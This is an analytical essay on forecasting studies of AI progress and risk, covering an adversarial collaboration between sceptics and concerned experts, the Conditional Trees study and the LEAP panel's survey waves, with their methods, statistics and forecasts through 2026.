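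Faster economic growth and a US law requiring companies to test AI before release, both common topics in debates over AI risk, had no value of information for the median person in either group. Much faster growth, of more than 15% in a single year by 2070, did matter to the concerned group, who gave it a 43% chance, compared with the sceptics' 2%. But of the 22 participants, ten said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

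For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would become much less worried if well-known alignment researchers did, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their views at all. Participants probably assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only for good reasons, and did not assume this of the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were planning to copy their peers.

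The study does not entirely rule out short-run expectations as a source of the disagreement. Participants never said how they would react to several surprises at once, and better questions may exist. There is also a mathematical limit to how far a confident sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The results do show that no single question tested would settle much of the dispute.

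### Different expectations for the long run explain more

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave an 88% chance. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

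In interviews and written comments, sceptics explained this long delay by saying that the last few percent of tasks might take a long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars. They also said that robots might lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

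The groups also disagreed about what goals AI systems would have. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For extinction caused by people misusing AI, the concerned group's figure was 0.5%, about 17 times the sceptics' 0.03%. Sceptics accepted that an AI could develop a goal that led it to kill everyone, but saw no good reason to think such goals likely. Many in the concerned group thought that most goals would lead a capable enough system to take resources people need to live.

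The organisers then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

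(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100%.)

The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, which looks like near agreement. Counting milder outcomes reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts for 2100 from about 170 to less than 5, and also extending the deadline to 3023 reduces it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, counting milder outcomes widens the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer deadline narrows it, to 10. The medians also don't fully reflect the disagreement, since at least three-quarters of the concerned group were less optimistic about the period to 3023 than the median sceptic.

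The best-supported explanation of those the study tested is that much of the dispute is about how soon AI could overpower humanity and whether it would try. But vague wording weakens the evidence. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader asked whether AI would count as the main force shaping the future if people chose to follow AI advisers that truly served their interests. Forecasts for the year 3023 are also little more than expressions of attitude, and several participants seemed to recognise this when they stressed how speculative their answers were.

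### Different views of how the world works

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. Sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future tend to fail, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

One participant pointed out that both sides were multiplying probabilities, but for opposite outcomes. If an outcome requires five independent events, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. Extinction is therefore unlikely if it requires such a chain of events, but likely if survival does. The calculation cannot settle which outcome requires the chain, and participants already had views on that before they took part.

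This explanation is plausible partly because it fits how the groups talked and whose opinions they trusted, and partly because the study could not have disproved it. Rosenberg and colleagues base it on their reading of the discussions, and did not test whether the same people would divide the same way over another subject.

### Conditional trees

The small effect of the best cruxes might just mean that people had not found good enough questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better ones by interviewing 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for events that would substantially change this estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had happened. Linking the events produces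 a tree with a probability on each branch.

The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, estimated the chance of each event and the risk of extinction if it did or did not happen. The team then compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, using the same value of information score.

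Nine of the 13 scored higher than all the popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best question, on whether by 2050 AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. The second-best, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year.

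Interviewing specialists seems to be a good way to find questions, though the popular questions were easy to beat because nobody had written them for this purpose. Even the best question removed less than 10% of the uncertainty. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. The adversarial collaboration had found much the same difference. However, the experts were all highly concerned and the superforecasters relatively sceptical, so neither project can separate the effect of expertise from the effect of already being worried.

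### What has happened to the cruxes since

Most of the collaboration's questions run until 2030. They can resolve yes before then, but usually can't resolve no. This matters for the METR question, because most of the expected narrowing of the disagreement comes from a no.

The mathematics question could also resolve to yes early, but judging by the participants' own answers, that would matter much less and should hardly affect their dispute about risk. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Under the original rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers makes the final decision. The sceptics had thought a yes twice as likely as the concerned group did, and the median sceptic's answers gave the question no value of information.

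The value of information scores depend on participants' estimates of how their forecasts would change, and participants may not have been good at estimating this. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts within weeks because of the policy response, one from 60% to 30%. Another question asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that a yes would raise their forecast of the risk to 37%. When the organisers asked again and allowed about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting forecast.

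### What 22 hand-picked people can show

The organisers picked people from the extremes, so the gap of 20 percentage points does not measure how far superforecasters and AI experts disagree in general. In the XPT, the median forecasts of extinction from AI were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's answer, and a single probability does not show how unsure that person is. LEAP later collected quantile forecasts, which do show this uncertainty.

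The selection of participants also made persuasion less likely. The sceptics had already spent months discussing these risks in the XPT and still put the chance of extinction below 1%, so anyone those discussions had persuaded was not eligible. The concerned group included people who worked on AI safety, and few people choose that work if they are easily persuaded that the danger is small.

The 22 participants had time, pay, moderators and a good grasp of the opposing case, and they still disagreed by a factor of more than 100. Discussion alone is therefore not always enough to settle such a disagreement, though the sample is too small to show how often it fails.

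Research on other adversarial collaborations suggests that they can change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in such projects usually run studies together, so they have new results to respond to, whereas the forecasters had only each other's arguments about events that were mostly decades away.

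## A monthly panel of experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025. LEAP sends out a short survey about once a month, and its organisers plan to continue for at least three years. It reaches far more people than the adversarial collaboration, which followed 22 people closely for eight weeks. In LEAP's first three surveys, or waves, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public took part.

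Panelists answer alone. Murphy and colleagues left out the XPT's teams and debates because debating had generally failed to settle disagreements there. They also require panelists to answer all or nearly all of the questions, so that no result depends on a handful of people, as some XPT results did.

### How people joined

The organisers wanted experts whom a policymaker might consult about AI. They listed people from four groups: highly cited computer scientists and lead authors of top-rated conference papers; economists who study technology or belong to a well-known panel of US economists; people who had worked on leading AI models or at heavily funded AI companies; and research staff at think tanks.

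| Field | On the organisers' lists | Completed a survey | Share | Final panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |

The last column sorts people by their current job. Its total is higher than the third column's, apparently because it includes people who joined by other routes, such as a recommendation from another invitee.

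Only about 7% of the listed experts completed a survey, compared with 60 of the 67 invited superforecasters, so the experts' results depend much more on who chose to reply. Most members of the public came from the institute's earlier projects, where they had shown they would put in effort over several weeks. The organisers later recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with no education beyond high school, because too few from these groups had joined, but the public sample is still unusually engaged.

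### Payment, prizes and background information

Each wave has five or six questions about the resources going into AI, what AI models can do, how widely people use them and what effects they have. Some questions describe whole scenarios for the future.

Experts receive about $167 a survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. These times are probably too low, because the timer stopped whenever someone left the page, even to look something up. The organisers also award prizes for accuracy, using proper scoring rules, and for the best explanations of forecasts. Human judges and language models grade the explanations, and the organisers keep the criteria secret so that participants can't tailor their writing to them.

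All participants see the same background information and, where possible, a recent figure to start from. This saves time, but Murphy and colleagues accept that it makes the answers less independent. It can also pass on errors. For a question on AI at work, the organisers told participants that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early draft of a study. A later draft gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the figure they saw but about four times the later midpoint. Anyone who started from 2% and applied a growth rate may have forecast too low a share.

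### Dropout and reweighting

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of completed expert surveys fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. The 23% looks too high for experts alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, and only 339 completed any of the first three surveys, so the number of experts cannot have fallen by more than 18%. The 23% may include the public, of whom 1,022 answered the second wave.

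Experts with ties to effective altruism were also overrepresented, making up about 28% of those who responded compared with 14% of those invited. The organisers counted anyone whose work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risks, and anyone whose employer had received money from the movement, so many of the 28% may not consider themselves effective altruists.

To correct for this, the organisers gave some people's answers more weight than others'. If the panel had differed from the invitees only in ties to effective altruism, each person with such ties would count as 14 ÷ 28 = 0.5 of a person, and everyone else as 86 ÷ 72 = 1.19. The organisers also adjusted for age, gender, experience, education, continent and employment at a leading AI company, one characteristic at a time, and repeated the process until the panel roughly matched the invitees on all of them. They gave the four fields equal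 weight too. People with ties to effective altruism made up 12% of the weighted panel.

The adjustment did not change the experts' median on the typical question, and the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations. This is good evidence that effective altruists did not drive the 2025 results, which mostly concerned technical progress and the use of AI. It is weaker evidence about the panel's 2026 forecasts of catastrophe, on which effective altruists are more likely to differ from their colleagues. Weighting also cannot correct for opinions that nobody measured. If economists who think AI is overhyped ignored the invitation, giving more weight to other economists of the same age would not represent their views.

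### The gaps between groups in 2025

Experts expected more from AI than the public did on most questions. The table shows medians, except in the last two rows, which show average probabilities.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Physics papers that involve AI in 2030 | 32% | 27% |
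| Medical papers that involve AI in 2030 | 37% | 30% |
| AI at least as important as electricity by 2040 | 63% | 43% |
| AI at least as important as the printing press by 2040 | 32% | 22% |

The gap between experts and the public on FrontierMath is wider among people with high forecasts. About 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of the public.

Murphy and colleagues use Cliff's delta to compare groups across questions with different units. Every member of one group is paired with every member of the other, and delta is the share of pairs in which the first group's member gave the higher forecast, minus the share in which that person gave the lower one. Suppose three experts answer 10, 20 and 40, and two members of the public answer 5 and 20. The expert is higher in four of the six pairs, lower in one and tied in one, so delta is (4 − 1) ÷ 6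 = 0.5. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to give higher forecasts, and a delta of 1 means that every expert's forecast is higher than every public forecast.

On work hours, delta was 0.29. Across all the forecasts where it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant more progress, delta averaged 0.16, so a person's group predicted their forecast only weakly. If there were no ties, a delta of 0.16 would mean that a randomly chosen expert expected more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public 58% of the time.

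There were 68 such forecasts, and the next table gives the share on which the public and the superforecasters differed significantly from the experts.

| Group | Less progress than experts | No significant difference | More progress than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 71% | 9% | 21% |
| Superforecasters | 26% | 69% | 4% |

This table makes the superforecasters look much closer to the experts than they were. Their average delta was 0.098, about three-fifths of the public's. Few of their differences were significant, mainly because there were only about 60 superforecasters. When two groups of m and n people do not really differ, delta still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √((m + n + 1) ÷ 3mn). With the numbers who answered the second wave, delta has to be above about 0.08 for a difference between experts and the public to be significant, and about 0.16 for one between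 experts and superforecasters.

Computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy researchers differed significantly from one another in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This rules out large and consistent differences between the fields. But with about 60 people in most fields, delta has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so a difference as large as the average one between experts and the public would usually go undetected. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, many of which asked for several dates and percentiles, so one unusual question can affect many of the comparisons.

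### Where the usual order reversed

Superforecasters expected more from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 than experts did. Panelists forecast what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. For 2040, the median forecast was 45% among superforecasters, 25% among experts and 15% among the public. Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 did not differ significantly.

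The public was more optimistic than the experts about 2027, with a median of 2.5% compared with 1.6%. Several panelists argued that the figure for 2027 should be low because approval usually takes more than ten years and no AI-discovered drug seemed to have entered the last stage of clinical trials. Many members of the public may not have known how long approval takes.

The public also gave more weight than experts to rapid progress in general. In the rapid scenario, by the end of 2030 AI writes prize-worthy novels, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The average member of the public expected 26% of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario fitted best, while the average expert expected 23%. Experts expected slightly more of the panel, 28%, to choose the slow scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented these answers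 as probabilities of the scenarios but later revised its wording, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The difference of three percentage points is small and may not mean that the public is especially excited about AI. People with no firm view might divide their answers evenly among the three scenarios, giving each 33%, and the public's answer is closer to that. On questions with a concrete unit and a recent figure to start from, the same people mostly expected less progress than the experts did.

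### Disagreement and uncertainty

Two forecasters who give different answers may firmly disagree, or both may be so unsure that the difference hardly matters. LEAP asks for quantile forecasts, which let the organisers distinguish these cases. They fit a probability distribution to each person's three values and then mix the distributions together. The variance of the mixture is the average of the individual variances, which measures within-forecaster uncertainty, plus the variance of the individual means, which measures between-forecaster disagreement.

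Suppose one person's forecast centres on 10 and another's on 30, each with a standard deviation of 10.

- Within-forecaster uncertainty: (10² + 10²) ÷ 2 = 100
- Between-forecaster disagreement: ((10 − 20)² + (30 − 20)²) ÷ 2 = 100

Uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the total variance of 200. If the two people moved their central estimates to 15 and 25, disagreement would fall to 25, or a fifth of the new total. Disagreement's share would also fall to a fifth if they kept their original estimates but doubled their standard deviations to 20.

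Across all the questions that asked for a range, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance in their combined forecast, and disagreement between them accounted for 51%. If every expert adopted the same central estimate but stayed just as unsure, the standard deviation of the combined forecast would fall by only about 30%.

The question on work hours illustrates the even split. The typical expert thought there was a 50% chance that the 2030 figure would be between 9% and 28%, and half of the experts' central estimates fell between 9% and 30%. The typical expert's own range was therefore almost as wide as the range across experts.

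Individual experts' uncertainty and the disagreement between experts are both larger for later years. For work hours in 2025, the standard deviation of the combined expert forecast was 5.7 percentage points, and individual uncertainty made up 65% of the variance. For 2030, the standard deviation was 22 points, and individual uncertainty made up 53% of the variance. These figures imply that the typical expert's own uncertainty grew from about 4.6 points to 16, and the disagreement between experts from about 3.4 points to 15. Experts nearly agreed about 2025 but assumed very different rates of change, so their forecasts for 2030 were far apart.

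Members of the public were more confident relative to how much they disagreed. Uncertainty made up only 37% of their variance. On self-driving taxis in 2030, the typical member of the public gave a middle range of 5% to 20%, while half of the group's central answers fell between 5% and 29%. For experts, the two ranges were much closer in width, at 27 and 30 percentage points. The public's ranges were probably too narrow, because it is hard to justify being so sure of one's own answer when similar people give very different ones.

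The split depends partly on the method. Three values give little information about how likely someone thinks an extreme outcome is, so the organisers have to assume a shape for the ends of each distribution. Squaring the distances then gives a lot of influence to anyone with an extreme forecast. The figures of 49% and 51% are therefore best read as "about half each".

### What the two sides argue

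In the first three waves, panelists wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts, including more than 600,000 by experts and superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues describe the common arguments but mostly don't count how many people used each one.

Much of the disagreement is about whether recent trends will continue. On FrontierMath, experts with high forecasts pointed out that the best score had been rising by around five points every couple of months. They added that the reasoning models behind this rise were new and had room to improve, and that letting a model work on a problem for longer raised scores further. Experts with low forecasts thought that the fastest gains were over and that scores would soon level off. They doubted that more computing time could overcome basic limits in how the models work.

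Two experts drew opposite conclusions from the same few years of AI development. One wrote that nothing since the release of ChatGPT justified expecting rapid progress in the next five years. Another called the progress of the last three years immense and expected highly autonomous AI systems to follow. A third described the rapid scenario as "unhinged". They all knew what had happened but disagreed about how much it mattered, so more data about the past would not resolve their disagreement.

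Panelists also disagreed about how much AI would change society once it became capable. Those who expected a large effect argued that AI would help to improve AI, speeding up progress further. They also noted that METR's time horizons were growing four to ten times a year, which would mean models doing weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. Those who expected a smaller effect argued that when one part of an economy speeds up, the slower parts become worse bottlenecks, as a canal does when world shipping grows. Panelists disagreed about electricity use, for example. Some thought that companies' spending plans and competition with China would make demand surge. Others stressed how long it takes to get permits, chips, cooling water and power lines, or expected companies to build in other countries. The median expert predicted that AI would use 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from about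 1% at the time of the survey.

Panellists sometimes disagreed about which past cases to compare AI with. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Sceptics started from the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Optimists mostly ignored that record or said AI made it irrelevant, and expected mathematics to suit AI because computers can check proofs. A mathematician on the panel replied that models could apply known techniques but showed no sign of the creativity these problems needed. The two sides also read the question differently. Optimists tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while sceptics tended to require a contribution that people probably could not have made without it.

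Panelists assumed different upper limits on demand for AI companionship. Some started from the half of US adults who report loneliness. One estimated that a quarter of adults go to therapy and expected the use of AI companions to level off at that share. The median expert predicted that 15% of adults would use AI for companionship every day in 2030 and 30% in 2040, up from 6%.

These explanations show what people find persuasive, but they may not be how people arrived at their forecasts, since someone can pick a figure by instinct and look for reasons afterwards. People can also give different reasons for the same forecast. In the fourth wave, some panelists attributed the high valuations of AI companies to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff.

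### The next waves and the first revisions

The fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters again gave similar forecasts on most questions. The median expert expected the total capacity of the world's largest data centres to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A quarter of superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by the end of 2030.

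Here too, the public sometimes expected faster change than the other groups. One question was when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The public's median was the end of 2031, the experts' 2032 and the superforecasters' 2033. The groups also differed slightly on entry-level hiring at large technology companies. For the end of 2040, the median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to make up 7.8% of new hires, and the median superforecaster expected 10%.

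The fifth wave, which included questions about AI's own forecasting ability, was published on 23 February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat one of the original 2025 questions.

The question asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists gave a probability for each level, so the average level they expected can be calculated. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and eighth waves.

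| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Following the same people prevents a group's average from rising just because its sceptics stopped answering. The 264 are about two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters who took part in 2025. Those who stayed may still have changed their minds more than those who left, perhaps because they follow AI more closely.

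Superforecasters raised their forecasts almost twice as much as experts did, and the gap between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters' most common first choice changed from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. News about AI in those nine months evidently affected the forecasts of people who follow it closely more than those of the public. Superforecasters may have moved further than experts because they revise more readily, or because they started lower and had more room to rise.

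Individual forecasts moved a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one, and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some of those people must have had good reasons, but it is hard to see what in those nine months should have made so many experienced forecasters expect much less from AI. Their answers were probably somewhat unstable, and if so, part of the disagreement that LEAP measures is noise.

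### Superforecasters with earlier dates

In the same wave, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than experts did. For example, the median superforecaster expected an AI model to reach 80% success in 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. The panel had not answered this question before, so we can't tell whether superforecasters would also have given an earlier date than experts in 2025.

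The groups agreed much more closely about the near future. Experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3.

Together, these forecasts imply that progress will slow sharply after December. Going from 1.5 hours, the record when the survey opened in April, to 3.4 hours in December requires a doubling about every seven months. Reaching 8 hours then takes only about 1.2 more doublings, so if that happened in the middle of 2030, each doubling would take nearly three years. The superforecasters' figures imply about 15 months per doubling, which is also a sharp slowdown. Perhaps many panelists had specific reasons to expect progress to slow after 2026. It seems at least as likely that they answered the two questions separately, without working out what the answers implied together.

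LEAP also asked about AGI, defined as a commercial AI system that could outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their peers, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The system had to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that a majority of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen.

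Experts and superforecasters both put the chance at 80%. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The experts' median forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They gave a 50% chance by that year on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, which they thought only 80% likely, and 0.8 × 50% = 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance under that assumption has to be 62.5%. This is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date around 2057, about seven years later. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

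In the XPT, superforecasters expected a simpler kind of advanced AI to arrive 14 years later than AI experts did. The order of the two groups has since reversed, but the definitions differ, and nine AI specialists are hard to compare with a panel that includes economists and policy researchers. The revisions on Silver's scale are better evidence that superforecasters became more confident in AI, because the same people answered the same question twice.

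Superforecasters were also the most hopeful group. About 70% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Roughly two-thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships, compared with 51% of superforecasters. With fewer than 60 superforecasters, each person accounts for almost two percentage points, so their lead over the experts on the overall question could easily be chance, but their lead over the public is too large for that.

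### Forecasts of harm

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered the dangers of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave such an event a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes.

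The most hopeful group also gave the highest chance of serious harm. The two forecasts are compatible because a disaster that kills 50 people, though terrible, is small compared with 20 years of effects on a whole country. Someone who expects AI to spread through hospitals, power grids and armies will tend to expect both more benefits and more accidents. The public gave a lower chance of serious harm, which fits its general expectation that AI will matter less.

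The organisers also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Participants gave one answer assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The table gives the experts' medians.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts thus estimated about five times as much risk by 2100 in the rapid-progress scenario. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity. The fivefold difference does not reflect speed alone, because people who imagine rapid progress may also imagine fiercer competition or weaker regulation.

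In the XPT, the median AI expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's experts gave a lower figure even assuming rapid progress. They come from more fields than the XPT's AI experts, which probably explains much of the difference, although the questions were not identical.

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress was rapid. The organisers also calculated AI's share of the total risk by dividing each person's forecast for AI by their forecast for all causes. The median expert attributed about 67% of the risk to AI in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one. Those who gave AI a large share said it was becoming part of almost every route to disaster, so a catastrophe unconnected to it was hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were large in their own right.

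Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the company had already released them. Some panelists expected restrictions soon because Anthropic had held back an earlier model as too dangerous. Others thought such voluntary restraint made government action less likely.

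The median expert expected Americans' reported cybercrime losses to grow more slowly through 2031 than they had in recent years, even if AI progress was rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at most work. Americans reported losses of $10.3 billion to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, which is growth of about 27% a year. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid, which implies growth of about 14% and 22% a year. Experts did give a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more under rapid progress, which would roughly continue the recent trend.

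### Forecasts of benefits

The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered the benefits of AI, again under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the difference between their forecasts for the two scenarios was smaller.

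Many panelists doubted that new treatments would reduce deaths much in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are weak and incomes are low. Their reasoning resembles the earlier argument about bottlenecks such as permits and power lines. Several of the more hopeful panelists expected AI to help by reducing poverty.

Experts predicted that life expectancy in the United States would rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and to 95 if it is rapid. Many panelists thought that richer people would gain most.

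The organisers also asked how much money the average American chatbot user would want to give up AI for a month. Experts and superforecasters both put this at about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress was rapid. Panelists pointed out that a minority of heavy users, who would demand very large sums, push up the average. New users who care less about AI could pull it down.

Even so, forecasters generally expected people to be about as happy in 2040 as in 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, people around the world rated their lives 5.44 on average in 2025, and most of the groups' medians for 2040 were around 5.5 or 5.6, whatever the pace of AI progress. Panelists noted that the financial crisis of 2008, the COVID-19 pandemic and the recent inflation had barely changed the global average. Some expected the new wealth to go to a few people, or feared that many would lose their sense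 of purpose.

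## What company staff and company leaders forecast

The 76 industry respondents in LEAP's first three waves made forecasts similar to those of the panel's computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, although many people expect AI companies' employees to be more optimistic about AI progress than academics. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons between fields were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce. The leaders of frontier AI companies were publicly predicting much faster progress than the median expert. Most of the industry respondents did not work at frontier companies, however, so this gap may not mean that those leaders disagree sharply with their own staff.

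### Few respondents came from frontier companies

Murphy and colleagues' initial industry list included 209 main contributors to leading language models and 370 engineers and researchers from private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. Some of these companies, such as Waymo and the software company Databricks, use AI heavily but don't build frontier language models. The organisers had to leave out ten of the 30 best-funded companies because their database had no contact details for staff there.

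Of the 76 people in the final industry group, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip maker Nvidia. Another 21 worked at other leading or heavily funded AI companies, or had contributed to a leading model. The organisers found the remaining 35 in other ways, such as through academic papers or recommendations, and classed them as industry because of their current jobs.

Murphy and colleagues counted ten organisations as top AI labs, based on the computing power used to train their models. Employees of these labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of the experts who answered the first wave, probably fewer than 30 people. They were therefore about 40% as likely to respond as other invitees [(8 ÷ 18) ÷ (92 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.40]. Long hours, high salaries and confidentiality rules may all have discouraged them.

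Several people who did join the panel skipped questions because they had inside information, so LEAP lost some of its best-informed forecasts on the questions where they would have helped most.

### How a real difference could go unnoticed

The four fields form six pairs, three of which include industry, so half of the 408 comparisons don't involve industry employees. If all 32 significant differences were among the 204 comparisons that do, about 16% of those comparisons would be significant. The true figure is probably lower, but we can't rule out 16% from the total alone.

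A larger problem is that frontier staff make up only about a quarter of the industry group. Suppose that the 20 people at the five companies differed greatly from the panel's economists, with a Cliff's delta of 0.5. In other words, one of the 20 would give a higher forecast than an economist about 75% of the time. Suppose also that the other 56 industry respondents did not differ from the economists at all. The delta for the whole industry group would be the average:

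(20 × 0.5 + 56 × 0) ÷ 76 = 0.13

The Forecasting Research Institute's second wave included only 57 industry professionals, so delta had to reach about 0.2 to be significant. The test would therefore usually miss even this very large difference.

Comparing the 20 frontier staff directly with the other 319 experts would avoid the dilution, but delta would then have to reach about 0.26. The average delta between experts and the public was only 0.16. LEAP would need about 150 frontier staff, more than seven times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between them and the other experts.

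Agreement between the industry and policy groups is only weak evidence that industry employees think like outsiders, because people who choose to study advanced AI at a specialist institute may expect progress as fast as company employees do. Policy researchers were the panel's largest field, and 75 of the 119 came from a list of organisations that includes Epoch AI, the Future of Life Institute and GovAI, as well as general think tanks such as Brookings.

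The comparisons are evidence against the broad claim that anyone who works in the AI industry forecasts very differently from an economist. They provide much less evidence about forecasts by the people who train frontier models.
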